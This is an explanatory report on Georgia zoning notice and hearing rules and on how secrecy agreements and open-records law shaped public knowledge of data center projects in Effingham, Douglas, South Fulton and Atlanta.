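In a longer process, the vote may come weeks or months after the hearing, and the Zoning Procedures Law requires notice only of the hearing. To find out when the vote will happen, residents have to rely on the state's open meetings law. According to the attorneys' guide, an agency must post the time and place of its regular meetings at least a week ahead, and post an agenda as soon as reasonably possible in the two weeks before each one. For a meeting outside the regular schedule, 24 hours' notice is enough. Someone who spoke at the hearing and wants to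 see the vote therefore has to keep checking agendas.

### Ten minutes for each side

Each local government must set a minimum time for supporters of a proposal to speak at the hearing and an equal minimum for opponents. State law requires at least ten minutes for each side.

If 40 opponents share ten minutes equally, each gets 15 seconds, enough for about 40 words at an ordinary speaking pace, and only if no time is lost between speakers. If the chair instead allows three minutes per person, three opponents can finish, a fourth gets one minute, and the other 36 don't speak. The opponents would do better to choose a few speakers beforehand, but they can do so only if they find one another in time.

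The rule entitles each side to the same ten minutes, whether it is one lawyer for the developer or a room full of neighbors. This protects the developer from a hostile crowd taking up the whole evening. Officials may give both sides more time, so a council can hear 40 people if it wants to. The statute doesn't require officials or the developer to answer questions.

A local government must adopt written standards for its zoning decisions and make copies available to the public, so speakers can find out what officials are supposed to consider. The standards may include any factors the government finds relevant in weighing public health, safety, morality and general welfare against an owner's right to unrestricted use of property. Since 2022 the standards have had to be part of the zoning ordinance, so officials must hold a hearing to change them.

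An opponent with very little time would be wise to read those standards first. If they include the burden on public utilities, a short statement about water demand addresses a factor the council has said it will consider. But state law doesn't prescribe particular factors, so a city whose standards predate the data center boom may not mention electricity or generator noise in them.

### After a denial

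If officials deny a rezoning, nobody can ask them to consider rezoning the same property again for at least six months. Under the 2025 amendments, if the denial leads to a lawsuit, the six months start when the case ends. Neighbors who opposed the rezoning therefore don't have to fight it again the next month.

The protection applies to rezonings but not to special use permits. It also requires a denial, so a developer who expects to lose could apparently withdraw before the vote and reapply sooner, unless the local ordinance prevents it. A tied vote may not count as a denial. In 1996 the state attorney general's office advised that a tied vote by a county board was not a "defeat" of the proposal, the term used in the law at the time. Legislators have since changed the word to "denied," which doesn't clearly settle whether a tie counts.

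The bar covers any rezoning of the property, so it can also work against people who would welcome a different plan. For example, an owner whose data center proposal fails in March cannot bring the council a plan for houses in May.

### Land that a city annexes

A city sometimes annexes land at its edge and gives it new zoning at about the same time. The nearest neighbors may live outside the city and be unable to vote for its council, as in Forest Park.

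State law requires a city to hold the zoning hearing, and complete every other step except the final vote, before it annexes the land. The city must notify the county of the proposed annexation before it finishes those steps. It must also publish a notice in a newspaper that circulates in the county where the land lies, and post a sign if an ordinary rezoning would require one. In *City of Byron v. Betancourt* (2000), the Georgia Court of Appeals voided an annexation and new zoning district because the city had not followed the procedures, according to the Syfert Injury Law Firm.

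An exception applies when a city and county share a common set of zoning classifications. The city can adopt an ordinance under which annexed land automatically keeps its previous use category without a further hearing, so industrial land would remain industrial.

If the county formally objects to an annexation, the dispute goes to a panel of five arbitrators, who can set reasonable conditions on zoning, land use and density. The panel hears evidence and argument from the city, the county and the landowner or applicant in sessions that must be open to the public. The statute doesn't give neighbors a right to speak at these sessions, so they would have to persuade the county to make their case for them.

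### Stricter rules for drug treatment and single-family zoning

Georgia legislators have written much stronger notice rules for other kinds of land use. From 1998 until 2024, a local government had to hold an additional hearing before approving zoning for a halfway house, drug rehabilitation center or other drug treatment facility. That hearing had to take place six to nine months before the final decision. The newspaper notice had to be at least six column inches, run outside the classified section and include a prominent statement of what the facility was. Because the early hearing required 15 days' notice, the whole process took at least about six and a half months.

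In Lowndes County, near the Florida line, neighbors used this rule against a planned campus for people recovering from addiction. Officials had already voted 3 to 2 for the project when the neighbors pointed out that the early hearing had not been held, and the process had to start again. The project won a second vote six months and a day later, but the organizers then learned that nobody had updated the sign on the property, so they had to wait for a third. Both votes were again 3 to 2. The founder, Brent Moore, described this to Eldridge in *New zoning law may help prevent stigma against housing for people in addiction recovery*, published by the public broadcaster GPB. The neighbors also sued, and the dispute ended when Moore agreed to build the campus in phases over five years.

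Legislators repealed the rule in a bill that took effect on May 6, 2024, according to LegiScan's *GA HB1073* (2024). The rule's history shows that Georgia could require months of warning about a specific type of project, with a notice that clearly named the project. It also shows how opponents can use each added step to delay something that officials have repeatedly approved, and a developer would expect the same from a six-month rule for data centers. However, the main objection to the old rule was that it fed prejudice against people in recovery, and no similar objection applies to data centers.

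The rules for single-family zoning are still in force. They apply when a local government proposes to amend the text of its zoning ordinance to allow multifamily housing in single-family districts, or to give owners blanket permission to depart from single-family rules. In addition to the ordinary hearing, the government must hold at least two others between three and nine months before its final decision. At least one of these additional hearings must take place between 5 p.m. and 8 p.m. The newspaper notice must be at least nine column inches and cannot appear among the classified advertisements. Signs must go up on each affected property, or every 500 feet if the change affects more than 500 parcels. Anyone can get a free copy of the proposal by asking in writing.

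Officials must then adopt the change at two regular meetings. The 2025 amendments shortened the minimum gap between those meetings from 21 days to 15 and set a maximum of 45. They also exempted a new zoning ordinance or map that applies to the local government's entire area. The fastest lawful route still takes about three and a half months.

The ordinary rules apply when an owner asks to rezone a single-family lot for apartments, just as they do when a developer asks to rezone a farm for a data center. The closest data center equivalent to the changes covered by the single-family rule is a text amendment that allows data centers by right throughout a city's industrial districts. State law requires only one newspaper notice of any size and one hearing at any time of day for such an amendment. Early notice may matter most for this decision, because the amendment could let all later data centers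 in those districts proceed without a public vote.

### *Hoechstetter v. Pickens County*

Georgia law requires a hearing but does not specify who must hold it. Some local governments have held the hearing only before their planning commission, and the elected officials then vote at a later meeting where the public may not get to speak. In 2018 the Georgia Supreme Court considered whether a hearing before the planning commission alone satisfied the law.

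The case came from Pickens County, in the mountains north of Atlanta. In August 2015, Doug and Lynda Tatum applied for a conditional use permit, the county's name for a special use permit, to host weddings and other events on 75 acres near the town of Jasper. The county published a proper notice, and the planning commission held a hearing in October. Several neighbors objected at the hearing, but the commission recommended approval.

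Three months later, on January 21, 2016, the board of commissioners approved the permit without holding its own hearing. The only public notice of its meeting ran in the county's legal newspaper that day, according to Kirk and Ajanaku in *Georgia Supreme Court Hoechstetter v. Pickens County Decision Poses Zoning Process Challenges*.

Some of the neighbors sued, arguing that they had not had a meaningful opportunity to be heard. The county replied that the law required one hearing, which it had held in October with proper notice. The trial court and the Court of Appeals agreed with the county, but the Supreme Court of Georgia unanimously sided with the neighbors in *Hoechstetter v. Pickens County* (2018).

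The court agreed with the county that one hearing can be enough, as it had held in a 1997 case about the city of Cumming. But Justice Keith Blackwell wrote that the "whole point" of the requirement was to give citizens a meaningful opportunity to be heard on the decision. The planning commission had no decision-making power, so speaking to it could be meaningful only if the objections reached the people who would decide.

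The only record of the October hearing in Pickens County was a one-page memorandum to the board that the county's director of public relations wrote nearly a month later. The director reported that the commission had heard from the applicant and that there were "considerable objections" from the neighborhood, but did not explain what any of them were. Because the board could not have learned from this memorandum why the neighbors objected, the court held that the October hearing did not satisfy the law.

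The court left open whether a planning commission hearing can be enough, writing that it "perhaps might" be if the elected officials received an adequate record of it. The record need not be a word-for-word transcript, but it has to be fuller than the one in this case. The court also warned that officials may need to hold another hearing if the first is too far removed from the final vote "in time or circumstance." It didn't set a time limit or decide whether three months would have been too long with a better record.

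For a data center, it probably wouldn't be enough for staff to tell the council only that 40 residents had spoken against the project. A summary of their objections on noise, water and property values, with any documents they had submitted, would be much more likely to satisfy the ruling. The ruling protects residents' ability to inform the decision, but it doesn't require the council to agree with them or explain why it disagrees.

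Kirk and Ajanaku suggested three ways for local governments to comply. A government could keep the single planning commission hearing and prepare a full record, add a second hearing before the elected officials, or replace the commission's hearing with one held by the elected officials. The second option gives residents the most chances to speak, but it requires more advertising and staff time and makes council meetings longer. The first saves the council time, but the government can't be sure how full a record a judge would want. The 2022 rewrite of the law still did not define an adequate record or require elected officials to hold the hearing themselves.

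### When a local government adds its own steps

The state rules are a minimum, and a city or county can adopt stricter ones. It could mail letters to everyone within half a mile, require signs for special use permits or hold every hearing in the evening. It could also require the notice to include the proposed use and its expected demand for water and power.

Once a local government adopts such steps by ordinance or resolution, it must follow them, which gives residents more protection than a promise made at a town hall. A city that requires letters to neighbors, for example, cannot skip them to speed up a developer's application, and a court could treat the omission as a breach of the Zoning Procedures Law.

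It also gives cautious officials a reason to add as few notice requirements as possible. Staff can make a mistake with every extra letter or sign, and the chicken-house case shows how an error of one day can affect an approval. A city attorney might reasonably advise a council to send early letters as a courtesy but leave them out of the ordinance. Residents would hear about projects sooner but would have no legal claim under that ordinance if the letters stopped.

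## What can residents find out before the hearing?

Before a hearing, residents can usually find out where a project is and what zoning the developer wants, and anyone can ask the local government for its records. They may not be able to find out who will use the building or how much power and water it will need. Developers often talk with officials for months before the first legal notice, and some ask them to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep details secret.

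### What happens before the first notice

A developer usually starts looking for land, electricity and water long before applying for a rezoning. It may pay a landowner for an option, the right to buy the property later under agreed terms. It asks the utilities what they can supply, talks to planners about zoning, and may discuss tax reductions with the development authority, a local public body that tries to attract investment. Companies typically ask for nondisclosure agreements during these talks, according to *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*, an article from the real estate news outlet Bisnow.

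Much of this is ordinary business, and a company still comparing sites may have nothing definite to announce. Microsoft says in *Putting communities first* that it buys land before it designs the data center, so it may not have every detail at the outset. But officials may have known about a plan for most of a year by the time neighbors get 15 days' notice of the hearing.

The company that will use a data center can be especially hard to identify. *'It's impossible to build without them'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that technology companies have often used code names and left developers to deal with local governments. A subsidiary with an unfamiliar name can also hide the user. Some developers have signed NDAs with their tenants and cannot name them even after announcing the project. Others are building on speculation and have no tenant yet.

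Private talks can continue after a project becomes public. In 2025, the developers of Project Sail, a $17 billion campus, kept in close contact with Coweta County commissioners while the county was writing its data center ordinance. The commissioners later approved the project. *Behind Closed Doors, Georgia County Rewrote Data Center Rules* (2025), from the environmental news site DeSmog, describes these contacts based on county emails. One commissioner arranged to meet representatives of the developer Prologis at a law office on July 29, three weeks before a hearing on the ordinance. A Prologis vice president met another commissioner on August 14 and wrote to all five the day before the hearing.

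Laura Beth, who chairs a residents' group opposed to the project, told DeSmog that the county had not met with her group about the ordinance. A few members had spoken to officials by phone, but one commissioner told her to put everything in a group email. Prologis described its contacts as part of the normal approval process. At a November hearing, an executive at CBRE, the landowner's broker, asked for looser rules without mentioning his connection to the project.

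### How an NDA works

An NDA sets out what information is confidential and who has to protect it, and the definition can be very broad. In Columbiana, Alabama, the mayor signed an NDA with a data center developer without consulting the city council. Hedgepeth's *An Alabama mayor signed an NDA with a data center developer* reports that it covered anything the developer considered confidential, in any form. The developer could therefore decide what the mayor was allowed to tell residents.

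An NDA in another Alabama city, Bessemer, required officials to destroy records, and its original text placed it under Georgia law, according to Inside Climate News' *Alabama Data Center Non-Disclosure Agreement Required City Officials to Destroy Records*. A Georgia agency could not lawfully destroy records under such an NDA if the state's retention law requires the agency to keep them.

NDAs are also common in projects other than data centers. Brandt Herndon, who heads the Effingham County Industrial Development Authority, estimates that 75 percent of the projects he works on involve one (Van Brimmer, 2026, *OpenAI in Georgia*). Bisnow reports that 25 of 31 local officials in a small Virginia survey had signed NDAs about data centers.

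In Georgia, a nondisclosure agreement does not override the Open Records Act, the state law on access to government documents. 41NBC's *Google’s NDA request in Monroe County sparks privacy concerns* reports that Google asked Monroe County, in central Georgia, to sign one. The county attorney told commissioners that the act would take precedence over the agreement, and they refused to sign.

An NDA can still keep a lot from the public. Most exemptions in the act allow officials to withhold a record but don't require them to, as the attorney Peter Canfield explains in the *Open Government Guide* (2025). A county that signs an NDA promises not to release records that it could legally withhold. Its officials also can't answer questions about the project at a town hall, and residents are unlikely to request records about a project they have never heard of.

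### What Georgia law lets officials withhold

Anyone can request records under the Open Records Act without giving a reason. If an agency refuses, it generally has three business days to cite an exemption, and it must release the parts of the document that the exemption doesn't cover. Three exemptions are especially relevant to data centers.

The first exemption lets agencies withhold "[r]eal estate appraisals, engineering or feasibility estimates" and other records about acquiring property "until such time as the property has been acquired" or the deal has fallen through. It covers records made for or by a government agency, so it seems to fit a development authority buying land for an industrial park better than a developer buying a farm.

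Another exemption covers "trade secrets obtained from a person or business entity" that had to submit them by law or as part of a bid. The company attaches a sworn statement identifying the secrets. If the agency disagrees, it must tell the company that it intends to release the information within ten days, and the company can go to court to stop it. If the agency accepts the claim, the requester has to sue. Courts require more than a bare assertion that something is a trade secret, but a dispute could easily outlast a 15-day notice period.

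The exemption for economic development in Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 323* (2016) allows some agencies to withhold documents about a business project "until the economic development project is secured by binding commitment" if the project involves spending more than $25 million or hiring more than 50 people. It covers only agencies in the part of the legal definition that lists state departments and authorities. Counties, cities and local authorities appear in other parts. Read literally, the exemption lets the state's economic development department withhold its file on a data center, but a county development authority would need a different reason to withhold its own.

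The Open Meetings Act lets a council or authority close a meeting to discuss buying, selling or leasing property. If it votes on the deal in the closed meeting, the vote isn't binding until members vote again in public, after disclosing the property and the terms. The body can also close part of a meeting if it has no other reasonable way to discuss an exempt record. The act covers gatherings of a quorum, so a developer can meet commissioners one at a time without public notice.

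Agencies don't have to write new reports or answer questions in response to a records request, so it is more useful to ask for documents, such as all letters between the developer and the water utility, than to ask how much water the project will use. The agency can't charge for the first 15 minutes of work, and it must give an estimate if the cost will exceed $25. A request made on the day the sign goes up might produce records before the hearing, but residents can't count on it.

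### Effingham County: OpenAI and "Project Gateway"

The best-documented Georgia case is in coastal Effingham County, where OpenAI plans a $20 billion data center. The Current GA's *Anatomy of a secret coastal Georgia data center deal* (2026) reconstructs the negotiations from more than 150 pages of records and from people familiar with the talks, some of them unnamed. Georgia Power arranged the first meeting between OpenAI and the county's development authority on October 30, 2025. In early 2026, Herndon spoke with OpenAI several times a week, and officials avoided putting many details in writing.

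At a town hall on April 21, Herndon said the authority was not actively considering a data center project, the local newspaper reported. OpenAI released him from his NDA on July 13. Eight days later, the authority voted unanimously to approve an agreement with Octans GA LLC, a Delaware affiliate of OpenAI. The agenda listed the data center as "Project Gateway." The deal was also called "Project Camellia" during negotiations, so a resident who had heard one name might not have recognized the other.

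The authority emailed notice of the meeting to seven people three business days beforehand and posted it on its building, but not on its website. Three OpenAI representatives attended, but no members of the public. The Current GA points out that a regular meeting requires seven days' notice. But the authority had moved this one from its usual date at OpenAI's request, so it may have required only 24 hours' notice, as other meetings do. Herndon said all the authority's meetings were open and few people ever came.

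The site's zoning already allowed data centers, so there was no rezoning hearing where residents could learn more. The Development of Regional Impact review, which can be an early public sign of a project, came after the deal.

Some officials who knew about the talks kept quiet even though they had not signed an NDA, so a ban on NDAs would not necessarily have led them to speak. County commissioner Roger Burdette told angry residents, "We didn't want to scare them away," according to The Current GA's *As Effingham County data center plan advances* (2026). County manager Tim Callanan told Van Brimmer that officials had seen no need for a public discussion because they believed the county's industrial zoning rules would protect residents.

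### Douglas County: water figures blacked out

WSB-TV requested Google's agreement for a data center in Douglas County, west of Atlanta, and received a copy with every detail of the water use and requirements blacked out. The station also found hidden water figures for a Microsoft data center and an NDA involving the company. One agreement with the Douglasville-Douglas County Water and Sewer Authority omitted even the company's name, according to WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026).

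Google had already disclosed in its sustainability report that the Douglas County site lost 366 million gallons of water to evaporation, according to WSB-TV. That is about a million gallons a day if the figure covers one year. A contract may reveal more, such as how much water the company has reserved for expansion. But it is hard to see why every figure in the agreement had to be secret when Google was willing to publish the site's actual consumption.

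Residents in Effingham didn't know that a project existed, while people in Douglas County could see the data center but couldn't read the terms on which it got its water.

### The case for confidentiality

Developers' most practical reason for secrecy is to keep the price of land down. Neila Wilson, a data center executive at Visa, told an industry conference that the price goes up "exponentially" once a seller knows who is buying, Bisnow reported. A farmer who doesn't know that the buyer wants a data center may accept far less than the land is worth to that buyer.

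This reason for secrecy no longer applies once the developer owns the property or has an option to buy it at a fixed price, because publicity can't then raise the cost of that site. Google had already bought land in Monroe County when it asked for an NDA, so it didn't need secrecy to protect the price of that land, though it might have wanted neighboring land too.

Competition between sites is a stronger reason for secrecy. OpenAI was considering several locations, and Van Brimmer reports that preventing the bidders from discussing the project protected its negotiating power. Other companies worry that early news will move their stock price or disrupt a facility they plan to leave. Local officials may also lose the investment to another county if they talk. But this argument applies until the company has chosen a site and agreed on terms, and public comments could most easily affect the deal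 before then.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told WSB-TV that data center companies have to protect proprietary and competitive information like any other industry. That is a good reason to withhold a floor plan or details of the security system, and neighbors rarely need either. To comment usefully on a project, they need to know:

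- its maximum power demand in megawatts;
- its average and peak daily water use;
- how many backup generators it will have, and when staff will test them;
- how loud it will be at the property line.

Developers often disclose a data center's power and water use, even though a competitor might learn something about its cooling system by comparing the two. Digital Realty published the initial computing load of its Forest Park campus. Project Sail's rezoning application gave a capacity of 900 megawatts and water use of up to nine million gallons a day, though WSB-TV reported six million gallons. Neighbors would reasonably want to know which water figure is right and whether it is an average or a limit.

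If residents know which company will use the data center, they can look up how its other data centers have affected their neighbors. If there is no tenant yet, the developer can say so. But the tenant may change after the rezoning, so enforceable limits on noise and water would protect neighbors better than knowing that the first tenant has a good reputation.

Some in the industry argue that early secrecy does little harm because the details come out later. TJ Ciccone, a vice president at Oracle, told Bisnow's conference that nearly every new data center goes through a public process that gives residents the information they need. That may be true of a rezoning with a detailed application, but Effingham's residents had no rezoning hearing. Other developers think secrecy now loses them projects. David Tolson, who runs DBT Data, said that sharing detailed plans before filing them won his company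 support in a community that had rejected five earlier proposals. His account is self-interested, but it suggests that a developer can sometimes manage without an NDA.

### What the technology companies have promised

Microsoft announced in March 2026 that it would stop using NDAs with local governments. Google, Amazon and Meta initially declined to follow, telling Ohio legislators that they still needed NDAs. Amazon changed its position on October 2, according to WSOC-TV's *Amazon ends data center NDAs with government agencies* (2026). Huamani reports that Google has also said it no longer requires government officials to sign NDAs, and that Meta is reviewing its practice.

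These promises should make it easier for officials to talk about projects by three of the largest users of data centers. Microsoft still intends to protect trade secrets and competitively sensitive information where the law allows, and will handle questions about existing records case by case. The promises don't bind other companies, so a developer with no tenant, or one working for a company that has made no such promise, can still ask a Georgia county for an NDA.

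### The four bills of 2026

Georgia legislators considered several ways to make more information public during their 2026 session. None of these four bills became law.

| Bill | What it would have done | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill 421 | Barred local governments and authorities from signing NDAs that cover electricity or water use | Sent to a Senate committee on January 27 |
| Senate Bill 436 | Barred the same NDAs and paused new sales tax exemptions for data center equipment for a year | Sent to a Senate committee on January 29 |
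| House Bill 1473 | Barred confidentiality clauses in elected officials' economic development agreements and required an independent study before a vote | Second reading in the House on March 4 |
| House Bill 1059 | Created data center impact assessments | Second reading in the House on February 2 |

The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 421* (2026), the "Data Center Transparency Act," applied to the power and water use of "any entity," so it would have covered factories as well as data centers. It did not cover a company's name, noise or generators. *Senate Bill 436* (2026) had nearly the same wording but omitted the word "authority," which might have led to disputes over whether development and water authorities were among the "other political subdivisions" it covered.

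The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1473* (2026) covered more subjects but fewer people. From July 1, 2026, it would have banned clauses that keep the terms confidential in economic development agreements between elected city or county officials and private companies, including agreements on rezoning, tax incentives and utilities.

The bill also required a study of each economic development project's effects on water, traffic, the electrical grid, sewage and public finances. The city or county would choose an independent expert, and the applicant would pay. Officials couldn't schedule a hearing until the study was complete, and they had to make it public at least 14 days before they voted. Residents would have learned much more than current notice rules guarantee, though not necessarily about noise or generators. The bill didn't define "economic development project," so a small business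 seeking a rezoning might have had to pay for the same study as a data center.

House Bill 1059 would have placed its impact assessments in the public utilities part of state law, not in the zoning rules, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*.

Limits on NDAs had some support in both parties. Ten Democrats and three Republicans sponsored Senate Bill 421 (LegiScan, *GA SB421*, 2026). Only Democrats sponsored Senate Bill 436 (PRIA, *GA SB436*), and only Republicans sponsored House Bill 1473 (PRIA, *GA HB1473*).

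It is less clear who opposed the bills. None of the four reached a floor vote, so there is no roll call. Inside Climate News' *Bills to Protect Ratepayers From Data Centers Fail in Georgia Legislature* reports that the transparency proposals failed along with every other data center bill, but does not name anyone who opposed the limits on NDAs.

In the Effingham case, Senate Bill 421 would have prevented the development authority from promising to conceal OpenAI's power and water use, but the authority could still have agreed to hide the company's name. House Bill 1473 wouldn't have applied to Herndon, who is not an elected official. The bill's study requirement covered votes by city and county governing bodies, so the development authority could have approved the deal without a study. None of the three bills on NDAs would have required officials to announce that they were talking to a data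 center company.

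## How do procedures differ between cities and counties?

South Fulton, Atlanta and DeKalb County all go beyond the single hearing that Georgia law requires for a zoning decision. They differ mainly in who is notified by letter, whether residents can speak directly to the elected officials who decide, and whether people can read the final wording before commenting on it.

The table compares the state minimum with the public steps in one case from each place.

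| Case | Neighborhood stage | Appointed board | Elected officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| State minimum | None | Optional | One hearing, which an appointed board may be able to hold instead |
| South Fulton: rezoning and special use permit | City information meeting, plus a developer's meeting if a landowner applies | Planning commission | City council hearing |
| Atlanta: West End ordinance | Neighborhood planning unit | Zoning Review Board | Committee and council votes, with no comments on the ordinance itself |
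| DeKalb County: data center text amendment | Five community councils | Planning commission | County commission meeting |

### South Fulton: letters to owners within a mile

South Fulton uses the same process for rezonings and special use permits. Under the City of South Fulton's *Procedures and Permits*, as amended through 2023, an application goes to a community zoning information meeting, then to the planning commission and finally to the city council, and the public can comment at each stage. Because the council must hold its own hearing, neighbors, unlike those in *Hoechstetter*, can speak to the people who will vote.

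The city must also write to every property owner within one mile at least 15 days before the hearing. State law doesn't require letters to neighbors. The letter must state the present and proposed zoning or the special use requested, so it should identify a data center as such if the project needs a special use permit.

Many people still won't get a letter. The city takes the addresses from its own tax records, which leaves out tenants and anyone across the line in Union City. Letters go only to addresses within a mile, so Yvonne Cole Boone, the homeowner who worried about a data center six miles away, wouldn't get one. Staff can cut the distance to a quarter of a mile for requests affecting a single lot, and a large data center site might be one lot. If the council postpones a case, the city doesn't have to send new letters.

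The applicant must post a sign on each street frontage by 8:30 a.m. on the 20th day before the planning commission hearing. If the sign is late, staff remove the case from the agenda. This rule covers special use permits, for which state law requires no sign.

A landowner who applies must also hold at least one meeting with interested residents before the planning commission hearing. The applicant then writes a report on the concerns raised and its response to them, and the commission and council receive a summary. Under the ordinance, applicants should be open to changes, but the process does not give communities "decision making powers." Residents therefore have four chances to comment on an ordinary application by a landowner, three more than state law guarantees.

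Applicants for industrial rezonings must file an environmental impact report too. The report must cover noise, air and water, but it doesn't have to cover electricity demand. The council's standards for a rezoning include whether the project would place an excessive burden on utilities, so a resident can raise electricity demand at the hearing even if the report leaves it out.

### The rezoning at Stonewall Tell Road

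In 2025, the City of South Fulton itself started a rezoning for a data center southeast of the junction of South Fulton Parkway and Stonewall Tell Road. The fullest account of the planning commission's July 16 hearing is Citizen Portal's *Planning commission backs city-initiated rezoning for data center with conditions* (2025). Citizen Portal uses AI to summarize videos of public meetings, and the AI gave the road's name three different ways, so the details should be read with some caution.

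According to that account, the site covered roughly 60 acres, with adjoining land for access. The commission considered a rezoning (Z25-002), a special use permit (U25-005) and an amendment to the city's comprehensive plan (CDP25-001), its long-term guide to development. A city official presented the case with Woody Galloway, an attorney for the companies behind the project. Galloway told commissioners that the cooling system would be a closed loop and would need no more water once filled. The city and Galloway reported that the developer had secured power from Georgia Power.

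The project would have to follow the data center ordinance that the council had just passed, which sets rules for landscaping, screening and lighting and limits noise to 65 decibels by day and 55 at night. The developer had also agreed to restrict construction hours and leave a 150-foot buffer on the southern side, where the basic standard was 100 feet.

James Hall Jr., a nearby resident, opposed the rezoning, citing heavy traffic and saying his power sometimes went out in good weather. He asked the commission to consider the effect on the grid. The commission unanimously recommended approving all three applications with conditions. It regarded power supply as a regional matter but suggested that the city use the findings of the Development of Regional Impact (DRI) review to track and reduce any strain on infrastructure.

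South Fulton started this rezoning case itself, which affects the notice residents could expect. State law doesn't require a sign when a local government starts a rezoning. The city's rules on signs and letters contain no such exception, but its list of required documents, including the plan for a developer's meeting, applies to applications "filed by a property owner." Read literally, the list lets a developer skip that early meeting when the city starts the rezoning. The city and the developer said they would continue their outreach, so they may have held one anyway.

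Another weakness in the ordinance's timetable is that it requires only one notice for both the planning commission and council hearings, 15 to 45 days before the council's hearing. With that hearing set for August 12, the newspaper notice could have run as late as July 28, after the planning commission had voted. A notice on July 15 would have given readers one day's warning of the commission's July 16 meeting. The sign requirement allowed more warning, since the sign was due by June 26.

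But the sign rule may now conflict with state law. June 26 was 47 days before the council hearing, and since July 1, 2025, state law has allowed at most 45 days when an owner requests the rezoning. An owner who followed the same timetable today might have to persuade a court to count the days from the planning commission's hearing instead.

The council's decision on Z25-002 is harder to establish. The council approved a new data center project that August, which fits the case's timetable, but Citizen Portal's *Votes at a glance* (2025), a partial list of the council's August 26 votes, does not include the case. The minutes of the August meetings would show what the council decided.

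### More notice, but no duty to post online

On August 26, 2025, South Fulton's council voted 6–0 to strengthen its rules on developers' meetings. Members said residents had repeatedly told them they did not hear about nearby projects in time, according to Citizen Portal's *Council adopts revised public‑participation rules after debate on social media* (2025).

Developers must now hold these meetings in person and online, and email council members at least 30 days beforehand. They must also mail notices to residents 45 days before the meeting, though the summary gives the deadline in one place as 45 days before a hearing. They can use a postal service that delivers to every door in an area, which would reach tenants as well as owners. The in-person part should be held in the city where possible.

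The new notice period is a large improvement on 15 days. Residents were still complaining of late notice in November 2026, but projects that went through before the change would have had only the older notice, and the new rules don't apply in other cities.

The council dropped a proposal that would have required the city to announce the meetings on its own social media, after the city attorney warned that a missed post could invalidate a zoning decision. Losing the requirement is unfortunate because a post costs almost nothing and might reach more people than a newspaper notice, but the attorney's concern was reasonable given how strictly Georgia courts enforce notice rules. The city can still post voluntarily.

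South Fulton also seems to require a separate permit when a data center replaces another industrial project. At a meeting about a proposed warehouse site, resident Sharon Hicks asked how the city would respond to a data center there, and the developer's representative said it would need its own special permit and probably wouldn't meet the extra rules, Citizen Portal reported. If he was right and the city treats such a conversion as a new use, neighbors would get a hearing before a South Fulton warehouse became a data center.

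### Atlanta: a ban and a request for an exception

Atlanta has much tighter limits on where data centers can go. *Atlanta banned data centers in most of the city* (Hansen, 2026) reports that the city council banned them around the Beltline and MARTA stations in 2024, then in 2025 closed several more neighborhoods to them and required a special use permit everywhere else.

An applicant for that permit must submit plans for water use, energy use and trees, and an assessment of new transmission lines, according to The Center Square's *Atlanta the latest to hit the brakes on data centers*. Atlanta residents are therefore entitled to a hearing on a new data center and to much of the information that state law does not require in the notice. Neighbors of the Fort Gillem site in Forest Park had no hearing on whether Digital Realty could build there.

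The same company now wants to build a $500 million data center near the West End MARTA station, inside the area covered by the 2024 ban. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution describes a 282,000-square-foot, 30-megawatt building alongside about 35,000 square feet of shops. The site is a vacant former printing plant, and Digital Realty estimates that cleaning up its pollution would cost $20 million.

Antonio Lewis, the council member for the area, proposed an exception in 2024. The neighborhood planning unit, city staff and the Zoning Review Board all opposed it, but the council's zoning committee approved it. Mayor Andre Dickens then wrote that data centers make it harder to develop affordable housing, grocery stores and green space, according to Axios' *Council shelves proposal to allow data centers in Atlanta's West End* (2024). Lewis withdrew the proposal, then revived it with new restrictions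 in fall 2025.

### The neighborhood vote

Atlanta has 25 neighborhood planning units (NPUs), groups of neighborhoods whose residents meet to discuss and vote on proposals such as zoning changes. The votes are advisory, but the city council rarely goes against them, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data center pitch highlights divide in changing SW Atlanta neighborhoods* (2026). In 2025, however, the council approved the redevelopment of Amsterdam Walk, a shopping center, after 77 percent of voters in its NPU opposed it.

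The West End site is in NPU-V, which includes Adair Park, Mechanicsville and Pittsburgh. Residents could question Digital Realty at a town hall on March 19, 2026. Neighborhood associations held their own votes. The Adair Park association opposed the ordinance 81 to 18, Atlanta Community Press Collective reported, while the Pittsburgh and Mechanicsville associations supported it on the condition that the company sign a community benefits agreement, a contract to invest in the surrounding area.

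About 200 people attended the NPU-V meeting on April 13, and they voted 105 to 87 against the ordinance. David Holder, who chairs the Mechanicsville association, told the meeting that people who lived near the site supported the investment, and he pointed to the GE Tower apartments, the densest housing nearby. Matt Garbett of Adair Park argued that housing and shops would be a better use of the land beside a station.

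Opponents also pointed to support from neighborhoods outside NPU-V. Johnny Floyd, a longtime Pittsburgh resident, objected that this diluted the views of those most affected. He has a fair point about who would live with the building, but the wider city has an interest in whether the council keeps its ban. Three neighboring NPUs and the Atlanta Planning Advisory Board, which represents all 25 NPUs, later opposed the ordinance too.

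The benefits agreement gave neighborhood groups something to bargain over that a formal hearing would not. Delvin Davis, president of the Pittsburgh association, told Capital B Atlanta that his group had asked for $35 million and that the company would not offer more than $10 million. He said talks had stalled. Hakim Hilliard, an attorney representing the developers, replied that other groups intended to sign.

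Even a signed agreement might not last as long as the data center, because such agreements typically don't pass to a new owner, while the right to build under the ordinance would. Residents who support the project because of the promised money would need the agreement to bind later owners, or the council to write the most important promises into the zoning.

The ordinance could also affect other sites, which people who attend the meetings only to judge Digital Realty's project could miss. Rough Draft Atlanta, a local news site, reports that the ordinance would open land near MARTA stations and the Beltline to any data center developer that met its conditions, including a maximum of 350,000 square feet, at least 10 percent retail space and closed-loop cooling. Capital B Atlanta reports a limit of 100 megawatts, more than three times the capacity of Digital Realty's project.

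### No more comments on the ordinance

In April, the newspaper expected the Zoning Review Board to consider the ordinance in May and the council to vote in June, but the board held its hearing on July 9. City staff recommended approval, but the board recommended denial. At the hearing, Hilliard argued that nobody had proposed a realistic plan for housing on the site in more than a decade. Resident Brittney Morton spoke in favor of the data center because, she said, nothing had changed in her 40 years there.

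Four days later, the council's zoning committee voted 6–1 to hold the ordinance, which stopped it from reaching the full council on August 3. Lewis and Digital Realty had asked for the delay. Committee chair Mary Norwood said Lewis gave no reason, according to Axios' *Politic-ATL* (2026).

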